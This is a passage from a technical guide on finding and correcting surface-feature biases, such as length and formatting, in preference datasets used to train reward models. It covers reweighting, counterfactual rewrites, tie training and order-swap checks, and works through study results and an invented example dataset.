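The weights described so far depend on features that someone has listed, but *Patterning in Practice* derives weights from each pair's measured effect on the trained model. Its experiments used a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, the Skywork preference dataset, and the RM-Bench benchmark. In RM-Bench's Easy split, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal, both answers have the same style, and in Hard, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate one.

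The method has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the data well.
3. Estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on each RM-Bench split.
4. Solve for the weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.
5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The estimate in the third step is called a susceptibility:

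effect of a pair = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

The covariance is computed across the altered copies. If the copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, the covariance is positive and the effect is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. A pair where a plain, correct answer beat an elaborate, wrong one could plausibly behave this way, although the method doesn't measure style directly.

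The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. The last row comes from a version with fifteen targets, one for each of the three splits in each of five kinds of task.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The method was designed to produce this trade-off, which narrowed the gap between the two splits from 45 points to 17. Accuracy hardly changed on Normal, where style doesn't help identify the better answer, so the reward model relied less on elaborate style but was no better at judging content.

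RM-Bench also isn't an independent test, because the method sets its weights to change the losses on RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is a fairer test, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen. A developer would need one benchmark to set the weights and another to check them.

The weights have practical advantages, though. Each one belongs to a particular pair, so people can inspect them. When accuracy fell sharply on harmless requests that look unsafe, the researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing those pairs. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore compute them once on a small model and reuse them on larger ones.

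### Adding pairs with matched content or matched length

Reweighting can only use comparisons that already exist. If long answers in a dataset nearly always contain more information, few pairs will differ in length but not in content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generated such pairs with GPT-4o-mini in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*.

They began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Call the longer response A and the shorter one B. GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses in two ways:

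- One kind of rewrite keeps the content and changes the length, for example by removing filler and repetition. This gives A′, which has A's content at about B's length.
- The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing or replacing details. This gives A″, which is as long as A but worse.

Next, Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and scored the pairs with a reward model. If the model scored A above B but B above A′, they took this as a sign that A had won because of its length. They flagged a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the model's choice, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). The new training set labels B as better than A′ and A as better than A″. It has about 199,000 pairs of the first kind and 214,000 of the second, which makes it about eight times the size of the original sample.

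On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with people 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining removed a strong bias towards length, but guessing would score about the same as the retrained model. The RewardBench averages were also close to chance, at 48.6% for the original model and 50.6% for the retrained one, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1% after retraining. These tests therefore can't show whether either model learned to judge content.

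The language models trained with these reward models did improve. Their length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the retrained one, while their average answer became 45% shorter. A competing method, ODIN, produced slightly shorter answers than this but had a win rate of only 12.2%, so short answers alone don't explain the improvement.

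This method works only if the rewrites do what they should. If A′ loses a useful detail, B may deserve to win, and the pair gives no evidence about length. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had kept or changed the content as intended. It rejected only about 0.2% of the rewrites meant to keep the content and 1% of those meant to change it. Either GPT-4o-mini is extremely reliable at this task or the classifier is lenient, and reading a few hundred rewrites by hand would show which.

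Rewriting can also introduce a source-model shortcut. In every pair of A and A″, the chosen response is the original and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rejected one. These pairs make up about half of the new training set, so a reward model could get about half of the labels right just by recognising rewritten text. The same shortcut works on the pairs of B and A′. A developer can avoid this by rewriting both responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they tested for length bias, and can then run the names-only test on the new pairs.

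In a neutral pair, neither response should win, so nobody has to decide which is better. RRM (2025), a method for training more robust reward models, adds such pairs. One easy way to make them is to pair a prompt with two responses written for a different prompt. Neither response answers the prompt, so the pair gets a soft label of 0.5, even though the responses still differ in length and formatting.

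Kim and colleagues object that RRM doesn't vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, so it may suppress differences in style without separating length from quality. Moya and colleagues point out in their paper on selective tie learning that both RRM and Kim and colleagues' method keep many added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues developed a related method called tie training, which needs no change to the DPO loss. It has four steps:

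1. Find or write two responses to a prompt that are equally good but differ as much as possible in surface features.
2. Choose the "winner" by a coin flip.
3. Mix these ties with the ordinary pairs.
4. Train on the mixture as usual.

The winner of each tie has to be chosen by coin flip. If the plainer response always won, the model would learn from the ties to prefer plain responses. With random winners, the surface feature doesn't predict which response wins a tie, and a model that relies on it incurs a high loss on its confident wrong guesses.

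The formula from the first section shows the size of the effect. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs and t the average squared length difference within the ties. Under the same assumptions as before, the weight on length becomes

w = (2/β) · (a·L − c·Q) / (a·b − c² + a·t·(1 − α)/α).

The ties add one term to the denominator and leave the numerator unchanged, so they shrink the weight towards zero but can't change its sign. The table continues the earlier example, with length gaps in the ties about twice as large as in the ordinary pairs (t = 4). The last column starts from data with no average length gap.

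| Share of ties | Weight on quality (L = 0.3) | Weight on length (L = 0.3) | Weight on length (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.04 | −0.08 |

Ties weaken both a preference for longer answers and a penalty on them, so they are safer than balancing when nobody knows how length and quality are related. They can also undo some of the damage from too much balancing.

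Moya and colleagues tested the method on their synthetic hotel choices. Each tie paired two hotels that were nearly equal in quality but had very different irrelevant features, such as lobby size.

| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No correlation | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed correlation | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The model with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A small remaining reliance on the shortcut could explain this, because unrelated features add random errors, while reversed ones only weaken each correct preference. In the neural-network experiment, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties. The benefit was small when there was little training data, because most errors then came from the shortage of data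 rather than the shortcut.

Adding these ties didn't reduce performance on ordinary test pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to DPO lowered performance. Their pairs were naturally close rather than built around specific surface features, and the winners weren't random. The hotel task is also much simpler than real conversation.

Finding ties is the main obstacle. Moya and colleagues built ties by hand or with simple rules based on features they already knew to be irrelevant, and they describe building them at scale as an open problem. Ties don't have to be exact, since near-ties have similar effects. Not all pairs whose labels flip after an order swap are true ties, and many differ too little in surface features to be useful.

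### Choosing which ties to add

A tie teaches nothing if the model already scores both responses equally. For a tie with score difference m and surface difference d, the training push is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

The factor tanh(m/2) is 0 when m is 0, about 0.46 when m is 1, and 0.96 when m is 4. Moya and colleagues use this to choose ties in selective tie learning. They train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep the ties with the largest score differences in either direction. Then they train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

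To build the pool, the researchers copied the winning response from an ordinary pair and changed only its surface features. In the hotel task, they replaced seven irrelevant fields with those of another hotel. A second task used pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe answer always wins. They inserted emojis into these pairs, usually more into the safe answer, and made ties by copying the safe answer and removing every emoji from the copy.

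The table shows accuracy after adding 500 ties, on test pairs with the correlation reversed.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, as did 500 on emojis. Moya and colleagues also tried a method that takes more compute and estimates each tie's influence on the model's use of surface features. In a simple linear model, it correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. The rule that takes less compute did about as well on hotels and better on emojis.

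Selecting ties by score difference carries a risk that doesn't arise in these tasks, where the ties are accurate by construction. With real text, a large score difference may mean that the rewriting damaged the answer and the model scored it lower for that reason. If 5% of 10,000 candidate ties lost content this way, the 500 ties with the largest differences could be mostly failed rewrites, and training on them would teach the model to ignore quality. A person or a second model should therefore check the selected ties, not just a random sample of the pool. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data and how many to add.

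### Repairing a source-model shortcut

Reweighting works badly when the source model predicts the label. In the earlier example, a strong model beat a weak one in 5,400 of 6,000 pairs. Balancing the two outcomes gives each of the 600 upsets a weight of 5. Labelling errors are concentrated among the upsets, so at the 5% error rate assumed in that example, 24% of the total weight would fall on wrong labels. The weighted data would also wrongly imply that the two models are equally good.

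Same-generator pairs avoid both problems because the same model writes both responses, so the source model can't predict the label. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from one model, ideally the one that will later go through preference optimisation, and has a judge compare them.

The drawback of pairing responses from the same model is that they are closer in quality, so more labels are unstable. At GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency rates in the SAGE tests, collecting 4,000 consistent labels would take about 4,800 pairs from different models or 8,000 pairs from the same model. Same-model pairs also cover a narrower range of answers, so a reward model trained only on them may do poorly on responses from other sources.

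A dataset can keep several generators if the matchups between them are balanced. Within each matchup, such as model A against model B, each model should win about half of the pairs. Balancing each model's total wins isn't enough. If A always beats B and B always beats C, B can win half of its comparisons while the model names still predict every label.

The safest way to balance a matchup is to pair models of similar strength before collecting labels. A developer can also let the weaker model write several responses and use the best one, but whoever picks it may favour length or formatting, so the developer has to run the surface-feature test afterwards. Dropping the stronger model's surplus wins after labelling is simpler, but it keeps all the weaker model's suspicious wins and has the same problem with errors as reweighting.

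### When training moves to another shortcut

Surface features tend to occur together, so making one less useful can lead a model to rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, using scores from a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score, with four training runs at each setting.

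| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark didn't change, and the model's tendency to give in when a user disagreed didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline.

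Lamparth and colleagues explain this effect as a switch from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers highly. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one, that shorter answers leave the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment also applied the penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning, not to the preference pairs. The same effect may not occur after balancing a dataset, but the result is a reason to check for it.

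Length is also tied to other features, such as whether a response sides with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and prompt, they found that responses siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Data that favour short answers could therefore also favour flattering ones.

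A repair can look successful on the measure it targets and still fail. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that subtracts the part of each reward that length predicts. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correction left the four newer models penalising length. In three of them, the penalty was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured longer or shorter answers. The overall figure did not show this because it combined answers to different prompts.

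They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or overcorrects. Their proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test data the same and changes only the language model that goes through training. Every test score is then identical, but the trained models end up different. Two measurements on the trained model's own answers separate the cases:

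| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Other surface features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Real gain with a new side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repair methods and found none with both measurements. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, though Lamparth and colleagues found two of those losses only in their own retests. Another twelve showed a gain, but their effects on the other features weren't tracked.

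After repairing preference data, the developer should run the surface-only predictor again, but that check is not enough on its own. The developer should also train a small model on the repaired pairs, or use a reward model trained on them to pick the best of several sampled answers, and measure what changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with two unrelated starting models.

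## Running the checks together on one dataset

The order of the checks affects the result because each change to a dataset alters what the next check measures. This section follows an invented dataset from raw file to training set as an example.

### The order of work

The raw file has 12,000 preference pairs, and the work on it has six steps:

1. Remove duplicates. Here 1,000 rows repeat another row's prompt and responses, some with the responses stored in the opposite order.
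2. Set aside a test set of 1,000 pairs, choosing whole prompts at random. This leaves 10,000 working pairs.
3. Run the order swap on the working pairs.
4. Run the surface-only predictors, both on all the working pairs and on those whose labels survived the swap.
5. Change the data.
6. Run every check again with newly fitted predictors.

The first step is to remove duplicates, because they count twice in every later figure and a copy in the test set would let a model score well from memory. Copies with opposite labels need to be judged again or labeled as ties. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language-model judges are to prompt wording, removed 67 comparisons whose labels contradicted those of other comparisons with the same text.

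The next step is to set aside a test set, before the labels are used to decide things like which features to balance. If the test pairs influenced those decisions, the results on them would look too good. The test set also needs more reliable labels than the rest of the data, ideally from people who see each pair in both orders. Pairs where the original judge changes its choice when the answers swap places should stay in the test set, since removing them would leave mostly easy cases.

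### How dropping flips strengthens a shortcut

The longer response wins in 6,200 of the 10,000 working pairs. Swapping the order of the two responses changes the judge's choice on 2,500 pairs, and the developer considers dropping them.

| Pairs | Number | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Longer response's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 6,200 | 3,800 | 62% |
| Flipped | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 50% |
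| Stable | 7,500 | 4,950 | 2,550 | 66% |

The even split among the flipped pairs is expected. Each pair has one verdict for the longer response and one for the shorter, so the stored label depends on which order the judge received first. If that order was random, the label favours the longer response about half the time.

Dropping these pairs leaves the longer response's lead at 2,400 wins but spreads it over fewer pairs. The information that length gives about the label rises from 0.042 to 0.075 bits per pair. More generally, if a share f of the pairs flip and a feature predicts the original labels with accuracy a, its accuracy on the stable pairs is

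0.5 + (a − 0.5) / (1 − f).

A feature that starts at 62% reaches 63% if a tenth of the pairs flip, and 74% if half do. Real flip rates cover most of this range. A consistency filter in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for music reward models, removed 9% of the labels for one quality and 11% for another. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges' preferences between model families, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs after the swap.

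That study shows the same effect with a different bias. Keeping only the consistent pairs roughly tripled its score for family preference, to 0.211. Dropping the other 55.4% of pairs, which all contribute zero to the score, would by itself multiply an average by about 2.2. The rest of the increase may come from a change in the mix of judges, because Qwen contributed many more consistent pairs than Gemma.

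Dropping ties also makes a preference in the data stronger. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a bias-adjusted version of DPO, used the MultiPref dataset and dropped the 26% of judgments that were ties. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the remaining judgments. If ties were as common in these pairs as in the whole dataset, counting each tie as half a win would lower that figure to about 67%.

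The formula applies to anything that predicts the label, including quality, so dropping flips doesn't necessarily make length more important relative to quality, but it can if the judge itself favours length. Suppose one response in each pair is better by 1 on the judge's log-odds scale, the judge adds 0.5 for the longer response, and the better response is longer in half the pairs. The score difference is then 1.5 when the better response is longer and 0.5 when it is shorter. With a position bias of b = 1, the filter keeps 60% of the first group and 42% of the second. This removes many of the pairs that would teach a model that longer isn't always better, and the longer response is now truly better in 59% of the remaining pairs, up from 50%.

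The interaction also explains why balancing should come after the swap check. If the developer first balances length by dropping 2,400 of the longer response's wins at random, 3,800 wins remain on each side. A third of the shorter response's wins are flips, compared with a fifth of the longer response's. Dropping the flips then leaves about 3,030 wins for the longer response and 2,550 for the shorter, so the longer response wins 54% of the remaining pairs and the dataset is no longer balanced.

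### Changing the data and checking it again

In the example, the developer drops the pairs whose labels change when the answers swap places, then randomly drops 2,400 of the remaining pairs in which the longer response was preferred. This leaves 5,100 pairs. The table shows how well different inputs predict the labels at each stage. The full-text model is a small reward model that reads the prompt and both responses.

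| Input | All 10,000 pairs | 7,500 stable pairs | 5,100 balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is longer | 62% | 66% | 50% |
| Length and formatting features | 65% | 70% | 58% |
| Generator names | 59% | 62% | 60% |
| Full text | 71% | 78% | 72% |

The last column requires new predictors. A predictor fitted to the original data relies heavily on length, which no longer helps, so its accuracy could fall close to 50% even if lists still predicted the label. The newly fitted predictor reaches 58%, so formatting still needs attention.

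The developer also needs to repeat the order swap on a sample of the stable pairs, collecting new verdicts, because some pairs keep their label in the first swap by luck and change it in the next. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, the developer has to raise the temperature or use another judge.

Like the TracIn filter described earlier, a filter based on difficulty can affect response length. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used one to select a tenth of the Skywork preference data, and the selected responses were much longer than the dataset's average.

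A repair can also create a new difference between the groups it balances. Annotators for the preference data in *JudgeSense* chose the longer response in about 70% of comparisons, so the benchmark includes equal numbers of comparisons won by the longer and the shorter response. In an earlier balanced version, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the comparisons in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased on length. Choosing at random which surplus pairs to drop avoids this.

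### Setting thresholds

A baseline with shuffled labels sets the lowest useful threshold. With 2,000 held-out pairs, about 95% of shuffled runs should score between 48% and 52%, so an accuracy of 65% shows a real association between surface features and labels. But statistical significance is a poor measure of how large a problem is, because with 100,000 held-out pairs, even 50.5% would stand out from the baseline.

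The surface-only predictor's accuracy is easier to judge next to the full-text model's. On the original pairs, the surface-only predictor scores 15 points above chance and the full-text model scores 21, a ratio of 71%. On the stable pairs the scores are 20 and 28, again 71%, and after balancing they are 8 and 22, or 36%. Balancing reduced the relative importance of the surface features, while dropping the flips made the remaining labels easier for both models to predict. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison in bits. In SNLI, the words that the two sentences share supply 0.289 of the 0.969 bits available from the full text, almost 30%.

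This share has no natural cut-off either. It can be high because surface features predict the labels well or because the full-text model predicts them poorly, and the full-text model may also use surface features.

The third consideration is how many pairs are lost. Balancing the example so that the longer response is chosen exactly 50% of the time leaves 5,100 pairs, but 50% may be the wrong target. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and twelve language-model judges chose it in 64.9% of the same comparisons. If people in the example chose the longer response in 57% of a random sample of stable pairs, matching that rate would leave about 5,930 pairs. The human rate is only a guide, since people can favour length too. Reweighting the stable pairs to 50% would leave an effective sample of about 6,700.

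*Users as Annotators* (2025), which filters preference data by how attentive each user seems, found that the best cut-off varied between settings. A stricter filter removes more careless labels but can leave too little data for DPO.

Most published thresholds are conventions. Zhang and colleagues state that their tolerance of 0.01 bits can be adjusted. In a dataset of offensive tweets, a list of offensive words supplied 0.563 of the 0.649 bits in the full text, leaving a difference of 0.086 bits. The dataset therefore passes a test of whether the text adds anything to those words at a tolerance of 0.01, but fails at 0.1. The length ratio of 1.5 used in *BA-DPO* to classify one response as markedly longer is also a convention, not a known point at which length becomes harmful.

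The earlier flip-rate formula gives at most 50% for a judge that has to choose each time and has no position bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Gemma flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so random variation can't fully explain its flips. A judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time would flip about as often as Gemma did.

This limit doesn't apply when the judge can call a tie. *mimeo* (2026), a study of agent skills compiled from experts' public writings, points out that chance agreement then depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that calls a tie 20% of the time and otherwise picks at random gives matching verdicts on 36% of pairs. If it calls a tie 80% of the time, that figure rises to 66%, although its choices are just as random.

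### What to record

Someone who wants to judge the work needs more than the final number of pairs. The record should include:

- **The flip rate for each judge**, with its ties and unusable verdicts. Suppose that two judges each labelled 5,000 of the working pairs, and that one flipped on 10% and the other on 40%. The overall rate of 25% describes neither, and dropping the flips cuts the less stable judge's share of the data from 50% to 40%.
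- **Surface-only accuracy before and after each change**, with the full-text accuracy and the number of held-out pairs. Breakdowns matter here too. For overall quality, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long. The gap between judges and people also varied by language, from −2.8 points in Hindi to between 7.5 and 8.9 in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu.
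- **Pairs removed, by task type and reason.** *JudgeSense* gives this kind of account for its 130 preference items. It excluded 607 comparisons without a clear enough majority and 102 to keep the lengths balanced.
- **Generator matchups**, with the number of pairs and each model's win rate before and after. Suppose that 40% of the 4,000 same-model pairs flipped, but only 15% of the 6,000 mixed pairs. Dropping the flips would reduce the share of same-model pairs from 40% to 32%, although these most resemble the comparisons that a reward model makes during reinforcement learning.

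The next table gives the removals by task for the example.

| Task | Original pairs | Dropped as flips | Dropped to balance length | Left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 3,000 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 30% | 35% |
| Coding | 2,500 | 400 | 500 | 1,600 | 25% | 31% |
| Creative writing | 2,000 | 900 | 300 | 800 | 20% | 16% |
| Advice | 2,500 | 600 | 1,000 | 900 | 25% | 18% |

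Creative writing lost most of its pairs to the stability filter, while advice lost most of its pairs to balancing. The longer response was preferred in 76% of the stable advice pairs. Before dropping 1,000 of them, the developer should find out whether those prompts needed detailed responses.

### An audit of five public datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm*, from November 2025, reports a much larger audit, covering five public DPO datasets. The largest, TuluDPO, has about 273,000 pairs, and the smallest, HelpSteer, has about 10,700 prompts.

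Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labeled each prompt's task type, difficulty and quality. The reward model FsfairX then scored both responses. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer mismatches.

The researchers built a new mixture from all five datasets. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX agreed with the label. They then dropped pairs whose chosen response scored below the 25th percentile for its dataset (the 80th for the code dataset) and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs.

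Training on the first mixture gave poor results on some coding and instruction-following tests. A breakdown by task showed that information-seeking prompts made up 31.4% of the mixture, down from 38.3% of TuluDPO, and reasoning prompts made up 5.6%, down from 9.1%. The researchers added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly weaker prompts. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks after DPO.

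| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without the labels FsfairX contradicts | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| All five datasets, filtered only by agreement with FsfairX | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| First mixture (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Final mixture (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on average with all eight models tested. Training Llama on it took 8 GPU hours instead of 11. Removing contradicted labels had helped with each dataset separately but wasn't enough to make a good mixture of all five. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few percentile cut-offs and that FsfairX's biases may affect the labels.

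As described earlier, FsfairX is much less accurate when the better answer is shorter, and it usually prefers bold text. Removing the labels it contradicts could therefore remove many pairs in which a short, plain answer was rightly preferred. The study reports no length test or order swap, and its benchmarks mostly check whether answers are correct, so they would be poor at detecting a drift towards longer answers.

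The study also doesn't compare against a random subset of equal size. In another test on HelpSteer3, the researchers kept only pairs whose reward gap was above the 60th percentile, and the average score fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. They conclude that large reward gaps don't guarantee a good training signal. But that filter discards about 60% of the data, and training on a random 40% might have lowered the scores just as much.

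### Testing the repair by training small models

The confirming test is to train the same small model on the original data, the changed data, and a random subset of the original with as many pairs as the changed data. If the model trained on the changed data does better than the one trained on the random subset, the choice of pairs made the difference, because both sets are the same size. Comparing the random subset with the full original shows how much having fewer pairs hurts performance.

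Reward models trained on the three datasets can be scored on the untouched test set, split by whether the better response is longer or shorter. Small language models trained with DPO on the same datasets can answer new prompts, and the lengths of their answers show whether output length changed. The results below are invented for the example. The test set has 600 pairs in which the longer response is better and 400 in which the shorter one is.

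| Training data | Accuracy, longer response better | Accuracy, shorter response better | Overall accuracy | Average output (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 pairs | 84% | 47% | 69% | 310 |
| Random, 5,100 pairs | 82% | 46% | 68% | 305 |
| Changed, 5,100 pairs | 74% | 64% | 70% | 240 |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better is 18 points higher than with the random subset. With 400 such pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference is clear. A similar split should cover formatting, since the model may now favor lists instead of length.

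Overall accuracy can be misleading because it depends on how many test pairs favour the shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that the chosen response was longer in 58% of its test pairs, which inflates the score of a model that relies on length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges tended to favour the more informative answer even when the image contradicted it. The judges scored above 65% when such pairs made up 32% of the data, but only slightly above chance when the share was half.

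The split also reveals overcorrection, which a developer would miss by looking only at pairs where style opposes quality. *Patterning in Practice* tested a length-only correction in a single run. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on pairs where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on pairs where the correct answer did. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

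The amount of training has to match too. With one pass over each dataset, a model trained on 5,100 pairs takes about half as many steps as one trained on 10,000. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* avoids this by repeating the retained pairs until every dataset is as large as the original. It also compares each filtered dataset with a randomly reduced one, and trains the unfiltered baseline with three random seeds to measure the noise. Repetition gives the model more chances to memorise the smaller datasets, but this affects the filtered data and the random subset equally.

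Very short runs can miss real differences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which presents a method for finding faulty training examples, compared equal samples of 2,835 pairs from different groups within HH-RLHF. The losses were nearly identical early in training, but later the loss on pairs that contradicted similar pairs rose well above the level of random guessing, while the loss on clean pairs kept falling. The small models should therefore train for at least one full pass, with several seeds for each dataset.
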